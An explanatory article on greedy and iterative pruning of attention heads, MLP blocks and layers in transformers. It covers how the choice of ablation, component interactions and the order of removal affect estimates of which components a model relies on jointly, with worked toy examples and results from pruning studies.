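# Greedy and Iterative Pruning as Estimates of the Joint Importance of Model Components

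## What it means to remove several components at once

Greedy pruning and iterative pruning switch off the parts of a trained neural network one after another, usually starting with the part that seems to matter least. Engineers use them to make networks smaller and faster. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks arrive at their outputs, also use the order in which parts were removed, or the set left at the end, to estimate which parts the network relies on together. Measuring this directly would require switching off every possible combination of parts. There are far too many combinations to test, and a pruning run tries only a tiny fraction of them.

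### Heads, MLP blocks and the stream they share

Almost every current language model is a transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. Its layers then update these vectors in turn, using two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks transform each token's vector separately. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) describe the residual stream, the running total of these updates, as a shared channel that every head and block reads from and adds its output to. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The model gives tokens with higher logits a higher probability of coming next.

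Because the outputs add up, an experimenter can remove one term from the sum and let the rest of the computation run. Every later layer then receives a stream without that term, so the outputs of later heads and blocks may change too.

### The indirect object task

Much of the evidence on joint removal comes from testing GPT-2 small on one kind of sentence. The model, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Researchers label heads by layer and position, counting from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied a task they called indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right continuation is "Mary". They measured performance as the logit of the right name minus the logit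 of the wrong one. This difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 such sentences, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads, where a circuit is a subset of components that carries out a particular behaviour. Three name-mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, matter most for what follows. At the end of the sentence, they attend to the earlier names, mostly to "Mary", and copy the attended name into the output. Four other heads steer them away from "John", the name that occurs twice, while two heads late in the network, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the margin. The model is tiny by present standards, but interpretability papers in 2026 still use the task. One good reason is that the circuit is so well documented that researchers can check new methods against it.

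### What to put in place of a missing output

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something that carries no information about the current input. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on another, randomly chosen input.

The choice of replacement value matters. Wang and colleagues point out that zero is arbitrary and that later components may depend on a head's average output as a kind of constant offset. They found zero ablation noisy and used means instead, computed over sentences with three unrelated names so that the average would not contain information about which name was repeated. A mean keeps whatever is constant in a head's output and discards what varies, but it may be a vector that the head never produces on any real input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic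 Interpretability* (2023) reports the argument for using values from another input instead, which is that zeros and means both take the model too far from activations that could actually occur. But these resampled values insert information about the wrong sentence.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two effects of every such replacement. Deletion is the loss of what the component contributed. Spoofing is the harm the replacement value causes by giving later components misleading information. To isolate deletion, they searched for the constant that hurts performance least. On the IOI task, for the median component, this constant did 11.1% of the damage of zero ablation, 17.7% of that of resampling and 33.0% of that of mean ablation. If their argument is right, most of the damage that zero ablation measures in GPT-2 small comes from spoofing.

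The replacement value matters less in other models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared zero and mean ablation of small groups of units across seven models. The two sets of results correlated at 0.988 or higher in five of them, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose average activations are often far from zero. The two methods also gave similar results for whole heads in Llama-3.1-8B. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five heads important for school mathematics and found that performance fell by 40.6 points with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation. The choice of replacement value therefore deserves the most suspicion in GPT-2, the model used in the standard test case.

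### Removal cost and the two-head case

A joint ablation ablates several components in the same forward pass (a single run of the model on an input). The removal cost c(S) of a set of components S is the intact model's performance minus its performance with S ablated, averaged over many inputs. On the IOI task, c(S) is the fall in the margin. Ablating no components leaves performance unchanged, so c(∅) = 0.

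Removing a component can improve a model's performance. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed the 96 encoder heads of a translation model one at a time. Only eight removals changed translation quality significantly, and four of those improved it. Removing several heads at once can also help. When Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, zeroed a handful of heads in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest rose from 40.0 to 53.3, although this is a difference of four problems out of 30.

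The marginal effect of a component i, given that S has already gone, is the extra cost of removing i as well:

c(i | S) = c(S ∪ {i}) − c(S)

When S is empty, this is the ordinary effect of ablating a single component. Michel and colleagues describe a head whose removal leaves performance unchanged as "redundant given the rest of the model", and it may no longer be redundant once other parts of the model are removed.

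An example with two heads shows why. Suppose that the behaviour is worth one point, except in the last row, where each head contributes one point of its own.

| How heads A and B combine | c({A}) | c({B}) | c({A, B}) | Joint cost minus sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither contributes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either one is enough (redundancy) | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Both are needed (complementarity) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
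| Their contributions add | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The first two rows show the same drops in performance when each head is removed alone. An experimenter who removes A, puts it back and then removes B will conclude in both cases that neither head matters, but in the second row that conclusion is wrong. Two heads are redundant if removing both lowers performance by more than the sum of the individual drops, and complementary if it lowers performance by less than that sum. The last column shows the interaction of the pair.

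Papers use "redundancy" and "complementarity" inconsistently, sometimes with opposite meanings. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) calls two parts redundant when their joint effect is smaller than the sum of their individual effects, reasoning that the parts overlap. The table lists this case as complementarity.

Measuring components one at a time on the intact model can miss a spare component, however sensitive the measurement. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Conditional Co-Ablation* with a small construction. In it, q is 1 while a main pathway works and 0 once it has gone, b is the activity of a spare component, and the output is q + (1 − q)b. While q is 1, the term with b vanishes, so removing b changes nothing and the gradient with respect to b is zero, just as for a component with no connection to the output. Once q is 0, the output equals b.

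Testing all pairs is not enough either. If any one of three heads suffices, every single removal and every pair of removals is free, and only the triple costs anything. In general c(S) is a sum of interactions, one for each non-empty subset of S:

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |A|) c(A), summed over all subsets A of T

For a pair, this reproduces the last column of the table. A set of k components has 2^k − 1 such terms, and any of them may be large.

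Real models behave like the second row. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name-movers together, the margin dropped by only 5%. Gong and colleagues, using their own prompts, saw it fall by 0.28 from 2.57. But when they also removed eight backup heads, which matter little until the name-movers are gone, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) found that two of the three name-movers, 9.9 and 10.0, were barely detectable in single tests. MLP blocks behave similarly. Performance stayed good when Wang and colleagues removed any one block after the first, but not when they removed all of those blocks at once.

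Redundancy among heads varies by model. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) removed whole groups of heads from vision-language models and counted the answers that changed. In Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5% of those answers changed only when more than one head was removed. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for most of the group's effect.

### Too many sets to try

Measuring c(S) for every set S is practical only when the sets are small. Gong and colleagues needed 2.9 seconds on one graphics processor to ablate each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads once, on 48 prompts, or about 0.02 seconds per ablation. At that speed, the 10,296 pairs would take three and a half minutes and the 487,344 triples under three hours. The roughly 7.7 × 10^14 sets of ten heads would take half a million years, and the roughly 1.5 × 10^42 sets of 72 heads, half the total, would take some 10^33 years. Llama-3.1-8B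 has 1,024 heads, so it has far more sets of each size to measure.

Faster hardware does not help much with so many combinations. Michel and colleagues called the combinatorial search impractical and instead removed heads in order of an importance score. Greedy procedures choose each removal based on those already made. Even one that re-tests every remaining head at each step needs only 144 + 143 + … + 1 = 10,440 evaluations to remove all 144 heads.

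### The cheapest set and the most damaging set

Pruning looks for the set of k components with the lowest c(S), whose removal does the least harm, while a study of importance looks for the set of k components with the highest c(S), whose removal does the most. Because these are different searches, the components that survive pruning are not necessarily the most important set.

A toy network from Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, shows that the smallest set of heads that preserves a behaviour can differ from the smallest set whose removal destroys it. Suppose heads A and B are useful only together and jointly contribute one point, while C and D can stand in for each other and contribute a second point. The smallest set that preserves the full behaviour is A, B and one of C and D. The smallest set whose removal destroys it entirely is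 C, D and one of A and B. Head D can therefore be pruned without loss if C remains, but it must be among the heads removed to eliminate the behaviour entirely.

Suppose a pruning run removes D and keeps A, B and C. These three heads are sufficient, because they still produce the behaviour with everything else ablated. But C is not necessary in the intact model, where c({C}) = 0. It becomes necessary once D is removed, since c(C | {D}) = 1. A run that happened to remove C first would have kept D, so a reader of the two results would name different heads as essential. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, make the general point that sufficiency to restore a behaviour and necessity to maintain it do not imply each other.

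Some authors therefore define necessity more loosely. Wang and colleagues include a head in a circuit if it matters after at least one set of other heads is removed. C and D both belong by that standard. The standard is reasonable for a complete description of the mechanism, but a pruning run does not test for it, because the run follows a single path of removals and never tries most of the sets that could make a discarded head matter.

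The surviving set may also be larger than necessary. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calls a circuit locally minimal if no single component can be removed while keeping the circuit adequate, and cardinally minimal if the network contains no smaller adequate circuit. A procedure that stops when every single removal would harm performance too much guarantees only local minimality. For example, one head might write something harmful into the residual stream while another cancels it. The procedure would keep both heads because removing either one alone does too much harm, even though both could be removed together.

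Showing that a circuit is necessary takes a separate experiment from showing that it is sufficient. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent the difference between living and lifeless things, treats its circuits as shown only to be sufficient, so it also removes their highest-ranked connections from the full model. Removing twenty was enough to wreck performance, and removing other sets of twenty did no comparable damage. That comparison matters because removing almost any large set does some damage. Li and Subramani subtract the damage caused by removing a random set with the same number of heads and blocks before they call a circuit necessary.

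The choice of replacement value matters even more when several components are removed at once. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, worked with much finer components, single MLP units and single channels of attention heads, in a model built like GPT-2 small. Removing the components his method identified changed the model's prediction in 81% of cases with zeros, 74% with means and 75% with resampled values. When he instead kept only those components and replaced everything else, the prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. His explanation is that most of what the model writes at a given position pushes away from the predicted token, so zeroing everything else also removes that opposition and makes the kept components look more sufficient than they are. Pruning away most of a network is close to this keep-only test, so the components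 that survive pruning with zero ablation may seem sufficient partly because of the zeros.

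## Removing from a fixed ranking and re-measuring after each removal

Pruning methods choose which n of a network's L components to remove by building the set gradually, which takes less computation than testing every possible set. Fixed-ranking removal scores all the components once, in the intact model, and then removes them in order of score. Greedy removal measures the remaining components again after each removal and then removes the one whose removal harms performance least.

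### The two procedures and what they cost

```
FIXED-RANKING REMOVAL
for each component i:
    score(i) ← c({i}), or a cheaper estimate of it
sort the components from lowest score to highest
S ← the first n components on the list

GREEDY REMOVAL
S ← ∅
repeat n times:
    for each component i not in S:
        measure c(S ∪ {i})
    add the component with the lowest result to S
```

Within one round of greedy removal, c(S) is the same for every candidate, so the candidate with the lowest c(S ∪ {i}) also has the lowest marginal effect c(i | S). If both procedures measure real ablations, they remove the same component first, because S is still empty, but they can differ from the second removal on.

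For example, suppose heads A and B can stand in for each other on a task worth one point, and head C contributes 0.3 points of its own. Removing A or B alone from the intact model loses nothing, while removing C loses 0.3 points. If we remove two heads using this fixed ranking, we remove A and B and lose 1 point. Greedy removal takes out A and measures again. Removing B would now lose 1 point and removing C would still lose 0.3, so it removes C, for a total loss of 0.3 points. But greedy removal does not always find the set with the smallest loss, because it never puts a component back.

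Fixed-ranking removal needs L evaluations to score the components. Greedy removal needs L in the first round, L − 1 in the second, and so on:

Σ (L − k) for k = 0 to n − 1, which equals nL − n(n − 1)/2

Removing 72 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads therefore takes 7,812 evaluations instead of 144. At the speed that Gong and colleagues reached, this would take a little over two and a half minutes. Removing half of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B would take 393,472 evaluations, each of them much slower. Removing seven whole layers from a 32-layer model takes only 203 evaluations, which helps explain why methods that re-measure by real ablation tend to work on layers and blocks. Removing several components per round saves time. *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks* (2026) describes a method that removes a small group of low-scoring units and then re-scores the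 rest.

Studies use the term "iterative" for different procedures, so a reader has to check the algorithm to find out which one a study ran. Michel and colleagues call their method greedy and iterative, but they sorted the heads once and then pruned them in that order. *From LLMs to LRMs* (2026), which reviews methods for removing layers, uses "iterative" for methods that re-score after each removal and "one-shot" for those that do not. In *One Shot vs. Iterative* (2025), iterative pruning means repeated cycles of pruning and retraining.

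### Michel and colleagues' gradient score

Head pruning by a fixed ranking goes back to Michel and colleagues. They multiplied the output of each head h by a mask variable ξ_h, which is 1 in the intact model and 0 when the head is ablated. Instead of setting the mask to 0 and measuring the result, they calculated how strongly the model's loss L (its prediction error) responds to a small change in the mask:

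I_h = E |∂L/∂ξ_h|

Here E is the average over inputs. The score comes from a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as a straight line in ξ_h. Following that line from 1 down to 0 gives

L(ξ_h = 0) ≈ L(ξ_h = 1) − ∂L/∂ξ_h

so −∂L/∂ξ_h estimates how much the loss would rise without the head. By the chain rule, this derivative is the head's output vector multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. One forward and one backward pass yield both quantities for every head at once, so no head needs an ablation of its own. Michel and colleagues note that the score is equivalent to a Taylor-expansion method that Molchanov and colleagues had published in 2017.

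They found it crucial to take the absolute value before averaging, since positive and negative effects on different inputs would otherwise cancel. The score therefore estimates how much a head affects individual predictions, whether it helps or harms them. A head that helps on half the inputs and does equal harm on the other half has a high I_h, even though the average effect of removing it is near zero. They also normalised the scores within each layer.

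They tested the method on an English-to-French translation model with 16 heads in each attention layer and on BERT, a text-understanding model with 144 heads. They had fine-tuned BERT to judge how one sentence's meaning bears on another's. In each model, they removed the heads with the lowest I_h first, 10% of the total at a time, without recalculating the scores. The translation model could lose up to 20% of its heads with no noticeable harm, and BERT up to 40%. Beyond those points, performance fell sharply. In versions of BERT fine-tuned for other tasks, the limit was sometimes 50% or 60%.

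A different experiment in the same paper shows that measuring removals separately can badly underestimate their combined effect. Michel and colleagues reduced one BERT layer at a time to its single best head, leaving the other layers intact. No layer's reduction changed accuracy significantly, although each removed 11 of 12 heads. If these effects had simply added up, BERT could have lost 92% of its heads across all layers with little drop in accuracy, but in the pruning run it could not lose much more than 40%. In the translation model, reducing even a single layer made translation significantly worse in some cases. The largest drop came from reducing the last encoder-decoder attention layer, which connects the French output to the English input. This lowered BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by 13.56 points from 36.05.

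Michel and colleagues also tried ranking the heads by their measured effects when ablated one at a time. Ranking them by I_h, which approximates those effects, was faster and preserved performance better. Noise is a likely reason the measured ranking did worse. Few single removals changed translation quality significantly, so much of that ranking was probably due to chance. Both rankings were fixed, so this comparison does not show whether re-measuring helps.

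Gradient scores of this kind are still used. *From Local to Global*, by Wang, Diao and colleagues, applies first-order, loss-based scores to attention heads and MLP channels in large language models, on an iterative schedule.

### Why a first-order score contains no interactions

The approximation extends to a set of heads. If removal cost is the rise in loss, expanding the loss around the intact model gives

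c(S) ≈ −Σ g_i + ½ Σ H_ij − …

The first sum is over the components i in S, and the second is over all ordered pairs i, j in S. Here g_i is ∂L/∂ξ_i, and H_ij is the second derivative of the loss with respect to ξ_i and ξ_j. A first-order score keeps only the first sum, so the predicted change in loss from removing a set is the sum of the predicted changes from removing each member alone, and every interaction is zero by assumption. The interaction between two components first appears in H_ij.

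Measuring single heads more accurately does not solve this. Actually ablating head i includes H_ii and all the higher-order terms that involve i alone, but no term that involves both i and another head. First-order estimates for single heads can already be very good. *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka et al., 2026) compared two methods that score heads one at a time. Activation patching measures the effect of inserting a head's output from one prompt into another, and attribution patching approximates that effect using gradients. In Llama-3.1-70B, the two sets of results correlated at 0.983 and shared 95% of their top 20 heads.

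Re-measuring after a removal can detect redundancy that the original gradient does not show. Gong and colleagues represented a spare component b with the output q + (1 − q)b, whose derivative with respect to b is 1 − q. This derivative is 0 while the main pathway works and 1 once it has gone, so b appears important only when the gradient is recalculated after the first removal.

The alternative is to include the second-order terms from the start. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) traces this approach for single weights to Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon, two pruning methods from around 1990. For GPT-2 small's heads, it would require estimating 10,296 cross terms, and it would still fail when three heads can all stand in for one another.

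### Recomputing gradients after each removal

*Greedy-Gnorm* (Guo and Sheridan, 2026) recomputes each head's gradient score after every removal. Each head has query and key weights, which determine where it attends, and value weights, which determine what information it moves. To score a head, Guo and Sheridan take the gradient of the size of the model's output with respect to each of these three groups of weights, average each gradient's size over a set of inputs, and multiply the three averages. They then delete the head with the lowest score and rescore the rest. One scoring round covers all the remaining heads, so removing 72 heads takes 72 rounds of backward passes instead of 7,812 separate ablations.

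They first confirmed that removing one head changes the gradients of other heads, even in layers from which they had removed nothing. They then pruned four models of the BERT family. On a financial sentiment task, BERT's accuracy fell from 96.82% to 90.08% after pruning left 27 of its 144 heads, going by the parameter counts they report. In all four models, their method kept accuracy higher than removal by attention entropy, a measure of how widely a head spreads its attention.

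This comparison does not isolate the benefit of re-measuring. Guo and Sheridan calculated the entropy scores only once, so the two methods differ both in the score and in whether they update it. Removing heads in the order of the initial gradient scores would have separated the two causes, but their baselines do not include such a run. Their gradient score also measures sensitivity to small changes in a head's weights, whereas I_h approximates the effect of removing the head by setting its output to zero.

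### Measuring the pruned model itself

Two methods from 2024 run greedy removal with real ablations. Song, Oh and colleagues (2024), in *SLEB*, remove whole layers. In each round they take the current model M′, leave out one remaining layer j at a time, and run the shortened model on 128 passages of Wikipedia text. The score of layer j is the average surprise at the K tokens of that text:

score(j) = −(1/K) Σ log p(w_k | the tokens before w_k), under M′ without layer j

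Each round permanently deletes the layer with the lowest score, and the next round starts from the shortened model. The procedure stops when it has removed the target number of layers.

*BlockPruner* (Zhong, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses the same loop with smaller units. It splits each of the L layers into an attention block (all the layer's heads together) and an MLP block, giving 2L candidates. In each round it masks every remaining block in turn, calculates the resulting model's perplexity on 256 samples of instructions and answers, and deletes the block whose absence gives the lowest perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise in the formula above, so the two methods would rank the same candidates identically on the same text.

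Song and colleagues also tried the fixed-ranking version, in which the formula uses the intact model throughout. For OPT-6.7B, a 32-layer model, the fixed ranking selected layers 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10 for removal. Each matters little while its neighbours remain, but removing a nearly unbroken run of them damaged the model badly. With re-measuring, the method removed layers 6, 7, 3, 24, 18, 30 and 11, in that order. The first three are also on the fixed list, but the other four are elsewhere in the network, presumably because the remaining early layers had become more important. Removing this second set raised perplexity on Wikipedia text only from 10.86 to 12.94, although the procedure does not guarantee that the set is optimal.

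Zhong and colleagues provide the cleanest test of re-measuring. They pruned six models using perplexity to rank blocks, once with the full procedure, which re-measures after each removal, and once by removing all at once the blocks that ranked lowest in the intact model. The table gives average scores on five multiple-choice tests after they removed 20% to 26% of each model's parameters.

| Model | Intact | Re-measured | Fixed ranking |
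| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama2-7B | 68.96 | 60.17 | 55.89 |
| Llama2-13B | 71.72 | 64.53 | 58.58 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 66.73 | 56.08 | 38.81 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 69.25 | 59.47 | 55.95 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 65.48 | 54.71 | 37.72 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 69.07 | 60.45 | 40.80 |

Re-measuring gave better scores in all six models, even though the fixed-ranking versions had lost slightly fewer parameters in five of them and the same number in the sixth. The size of the advantage varied widely. Guessing would score about 35 on these tests, so three of the models pruned from a fixed ranking had lost most of their ability to do them. The other three scored only a few points below their re-measured counterparts. Interactions evidently distort a fixed ranking more in some models than in others.

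The re-measured runs also show that a block's marginal effect changes as other blocks are removed. In both Llama2 models, the early removals were all attention blocks, and later ones also included MLP blocks. When Zhong and colleagues removed only attention blocks, performance held up as well as in the mixed runs until about 17% of the parameters were gone, then fell sharply. One would expect this if attention blocks can compensate for one another until too few remain.

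Re-measuring does not make up for a poor score. Zhong and colleagues repeated the procedure with two local scores, which compare only a block's input with its output. At low pruning levels the results were sometimes as good as with perplexity, but at higher levels performance collapsed. Even when updated, these scores do not measure how removing a block affects the model's final output.

In *Hopscotch*, Eyceoz, Nayak and colleagues (2025) compared the two procedures for attention blocks, calling the fixed ranking "full greedy" and the re-measured version "iterative greedy". After nine removals, the average loss was 0.2765 with the fixed ranking and 0.2247 with re-measuring. The re-measured model could lose two more blocks before its loss reached that of the fixed-ranking model. But they also trained four scaling factors in every layer, which strengthen or weaken the outputs of its blocks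 and the stream passing around them. To test a candidate, they removed it and recorded the average loss while the factors trained for one pass through the data. After each actual removal, they trained the factors for longer. The gain from re-measuring is therefore mixed with the effect of repeatedly adjusting the surviving blocks, which makes the result weaker evidence than Zhong and colleagues' table.

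Re-measuring does not always give better results, either. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) compares removing a quarter of a model's layers all at once, from a fixed ranking, with removing them using updated accuracy-based scores. Updating usually helped, but the fixed ranking did slightly better on a few datasets, including HellaSwag and OpenBookQA. The suggested explanation is that the training questions used for scoring differed from the test questions.

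Greedy removal finds components whose removal does little harm on the text used to measure it, but the harm may differ on other text. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) reports results for three 8-billion-parameter models after greedy removal guided by perplexity on C4, a collection of web text. With nine layers removed, one model had the lowest perplexity of the three on C4 (21.71) but by far the highest on LAMBADA, a set of story passages (93.28, against 42.92 and 38.92).

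The extra computation is manageable for layers. Song and colleagues pruned a fifth of the layers from Llama-2-7B in 113 seconds on one GPU. The 70-billion-parameter version took about an hour and a half on two GPUs. Zhong and colleagues' finer procedure took 45 minutes on the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with two minutes for ShortGPT, which ranks layers once by how little they change their input.

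### Fixed rankings in current research

Interpretability researchers still use fixed rankings. Pinier and colleagues gave 17 language models of 3 to 72 billion parameters a pattern task in which, for example, the sequence AAABAAA continues with B. They scored every head in several ways, including its activation-patching effect and how closely its outputs resembled brain recordings from people doing the same task. For each score, they zero-ablated heads cumulatively from the highest-ranked down, without re-scoring, and compared the damage with that from ablating five random sets of the same size.

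These runs use fixed-ranking removal to find heads whose removal does damage, rather than heads that can be removed with little loss. Removing heads in the patching order did the most damage. With 12.5% of heads removed, accuracy had fallen 42.6 percentage points more than with random removal. For the brain-based order, the extra loss never exceeded 12.8 points. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the 125 heads with the highest patching scores, 2.4% of the total, reduced accuracy from 71.5% to below the 25% expected from guessing.

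A fixed ranking is reasonable here because Pinier and colleagues wanted to know whether a score assigned in advance predicts which heads matter. Re-scoring after each removal would have tested a series of different scores. But the fixed ranking cannot show that low-ranked heads are unimportant, since some may be backup heads that matter only after other heads are removed.

In one of their results, removing heads that attend mainly to the odd item in a sequence did less harm than random removal, by 14 points when 30% of heads had been removed. A random set that large will contain some heads the task depends on, so an order that happens to remove those heads late will do less harm than random removal, even if removing the other heads doesn't help the model.

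### Retraining the survivors between removals

In most of the experiments above, the surviving components keep their original weights. Many pruning methods instead retrain the model after each round of removals to recover lost performance, which makes sense when the goal is a small, accurate model. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) cites a comparison on vision models and a small language model in which a single cut worked better at low pruning levels and repeated cycles of pruning and retraining worked better at high ones. With a fixed retraining budget, the crossover came near 80% pruning.

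The marginal effect c(i | S) compares two ablations of the same trained model. Retraining after a removal changes the weights of the remaining components, which may take over functions that the removed components performed. The next measurement therefore estimates importance in the retrained model rather than the original. A component may survive pruning because the original model depended on it, or because it was easy to retrain.

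Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) give an early example with attention heads in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*. They attached a gate to each head of a trained translation model and continued training with a penalty on the number of open gates, so the weights could adapt as gates closed. In an English-to-Russian model, they removed 38 of 48 encoder heads with a loss of only 0.15 BLEU, and heads with recognisable specialised roles were removed last. Michel and colleagues, who did not retrain, could remove only about 20% of the heads in their translation model before performance suffered. The two figures are not directly comparable because the models and languages differ, but one would expect a gap in this direction if training lets the remaining heads adapt.

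*When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) reports that even the worst subnetworks of heads and MLP blocks that the researchers could select from BERT remained highly trainable. If nearly any large enough subset can learn the task, good performance after retraining is weak evidence of which subset the original model used.

Even very light retraining can obscure the effect of removing components. The scaling factors of Eyceoz and colleagues amount to only 128 numbers in an 8-billion-parameter model. After they removed four attention blocks from Llama-3.1-8B and trained the factors, its strict-format score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 66.94 to 77.03. Training the factors with every block still in place raised the score to 77.48, so the improvement came from the training and is not evidence that the four blocks had been hurting performance.

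*Prune&Comp* (2025), however, points out that every removal damages the model and so makes the remaining layers harder to assess. Its method therefore adjusts the magnitude of the signal to compensate for each removal before measuring again. The concern is fair, because a layer's marginal effect in a badly damaged model may be a poor guide to its role in the undamaged one. But compensation also hides some of the damage that a study of joint importance is meant to measure. The method in *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks* instead leaves the weights unchanged throughout the pruning stage, so that training cannot make up for the removals.

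Keeping the weights fixed does not fully remove the problem, because selection alone can produce a capable network. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that pruning a sufficiently large random transformer can approximate any given transformer. The random network was not performing the task before pruning, so the parts that remain cannot be the ones it used to perform it. This is much harder to do by choosing among 144 whole heads, but a search that keeps whatever scores best can still end with a combination that the intact model never relied on.

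## Why the order of removal changes the answer

As long as the weights and replacement values stay fixed, the removal cost c(S) depends only on which components S contains. Switching off the same ten heads gives the same network and the same c(S) whether one starts from the first layer or the last. The order does affect which components a procedure puts in S and how much of c(S) each of them appears to cause.

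### One total, many ways to divide it

Call the components s₁, s₂, …, s_n in order of removal, and let S_t be the set of the first t. Adding up their marginal effects gives a telescoping sum, in which every intermediate cost appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

[c(S₁) − c(∅)] + [c(S₂) − c(S₁)] + … + [c(S_n) − c(S_{n−1})] = c(S_n)

The marginal effects add up to the same total in every order, but one component's share of that total can be anywhere from none to all of it. If either A or B alone is enough for a task, and removing both lowers the score by 6 points, then removing A first gives a marginal effect of 0 for A and 6 for B. Removing B first swaps the two numbers, and both results are accurate.

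The total depends on the order if something other than the set of removed components changes along the way, such as when the experimenter retrains the model between removals. The same is true of mean ablation if the experimenter recalculates the averages after each removal, because the value that replaces a head then depends on which heads were already missing.

### What a greedy step measures

A component's share depends on its interactions with other components. The interaction I(T), defined earlier, adds and subtracts the costs of T's subsets. Adding up the interactions of every non-empty subset of S gives back the removal cost:

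c(S) = Σ I(T), summed over all non-empty subsets T of S

This is the Möbius decomposition. It holds because the c(A) terms on the right cancel for every subset A smaller than S. If A lacks m members of S, then "m choose j" subsets of S consist of A plus j of the missing members, and their signs alternate with j. The coefficients of c(A) therefore sum to (1 − 1)^m, which is zero, so only c(S) remains.

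Now remove one more component, u. Every interaction that does not involve u appears in both c(S ∪ {u}) and c(S), so it cancels when we subtract one from the other:

c(u | S) = I({u}) + Σ I({u, s}) + Σ I({u, s, s′}) + …

The first sum is over the members s of S, the second is over pairs of members, and so on up to S as a whole. Gong and colleagues prove this formula for the model's full list of logits. The marginal effect of u is its effect when removed alone from the intact model, plus all its interactions with components already removed.

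When ten heads have already been removed, the marginal effect of u is a sum of 1,024 terms, but measuring it takes only two ablations, one of S and one of S with u. These ablations reveal only the sum, in which positive and negative interactions may cancel. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris suggest a similar shortcut for a group of heads, which is to compare the effect of ablating them together with the sum of their separate effects. The heads must interact if the two values differ, but equal values could mean either that there are no interactions or that they cancel.

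The formula also shows that when greedy removal compares candidates, it ignores their interactions with components that are still present. MacLeod and colleagues warn, "If you aren't measuring interactions, notice that you are assuming they are 0." The interaction between u and v enters the calculation only when the second of them is removed, and all of it then counts towards that component.

### Interchangeable heads

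Two small examples show when this matters. In Game 1, heads A and B are interchangeable. Removing only one of them doesn't affect performance, but removing both lowers it by 6. Removing head C lowers performance by 4, whatever else is missing. The only non-zero interactions are I({C}) = 4 and I({A, B}) = 6, so removing all three heads lowers performance by 10.

Suppose we want to remove two heads while reducing performance as little as possible. Ablating A, B and C individually gives scores of 0, 0 and 4, so we would remove A and B if we followed this fixed ranking, for a combined score of 6.

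Ranking by Shapley value leads to the same choice. The Shapley value averages a component's marginal effect over every possible order of removal. B is removed before A in half of the orders, so A's average is (0 + 6)/2 = 3. B's is also 3, and C's is 4. These values add up to 10, the effect of removing all three heads, but the values for a smaller set need not add up to the effect of removing that set. For example, the values for A and C add up to 7, although removing both has an effect of only 4.

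Greedy removal starts with a tie between A and B. Suppose it removes A. Removing B next would bring the total increase in loss to 6, while removing C would bring it to 4, so it removes C and reaches the optimum.

But the tie-break decides which head looks essential. If the run continues to the end, it removes the heads in the order A, C, B, and a reader who treats late removal as a sign of importance will call B the most important head and A the least. If the tie had gone the other way, the order would have been B, C, A, and the reader would have concluded the opposite. Exact ties are rare in a real model, but chance differences between test sentences can decide which of two near-equal heads goes first. One way to detect this is to put A back, remove B instead and measure again. If the result hardly changes, the run has shown only that the model needs one of the two.

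Greedy damage search fails to find the most harmful pair in this game. It removes C first, because removing C alone does 4 points of damage and removing any of the others alone does none. With C gone, removing either A or B still adds no damage, so the search ends with 4 points of damage, although removing A and B together would have done 6. Re-measuring does not help, because neither A nor B does enough damage alone to be removed first.

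### Heads that are useful only together

In Game 2, removing head D lowers performance by 1.5 whatever else is missing. Heads E and F are useful only together, so removing either one lowers performance by 2, and removing both also lowers it by 2. Their interaction is 2 − (2 + 2) = −2.

Greedy removal takes D first because removing it alone does the least damage, 1.5. It then takes E or F, which adds 2, for a total of 3.5. The optimum is to remove E and F, for a total of 2, because once one is gone, removing the other does no further damage. The first greedy step does not detect this because it tests single removals while both E and F are present. A fixed ranking by single ablations also selects D and one of E or F. The Shapley ranking finds the optimum because it averages the damage over removal orders. The damage from removing E is 2 if it goes before F and zero if it goes after, so its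 average is 1, as is F's, while D's is 1.5.

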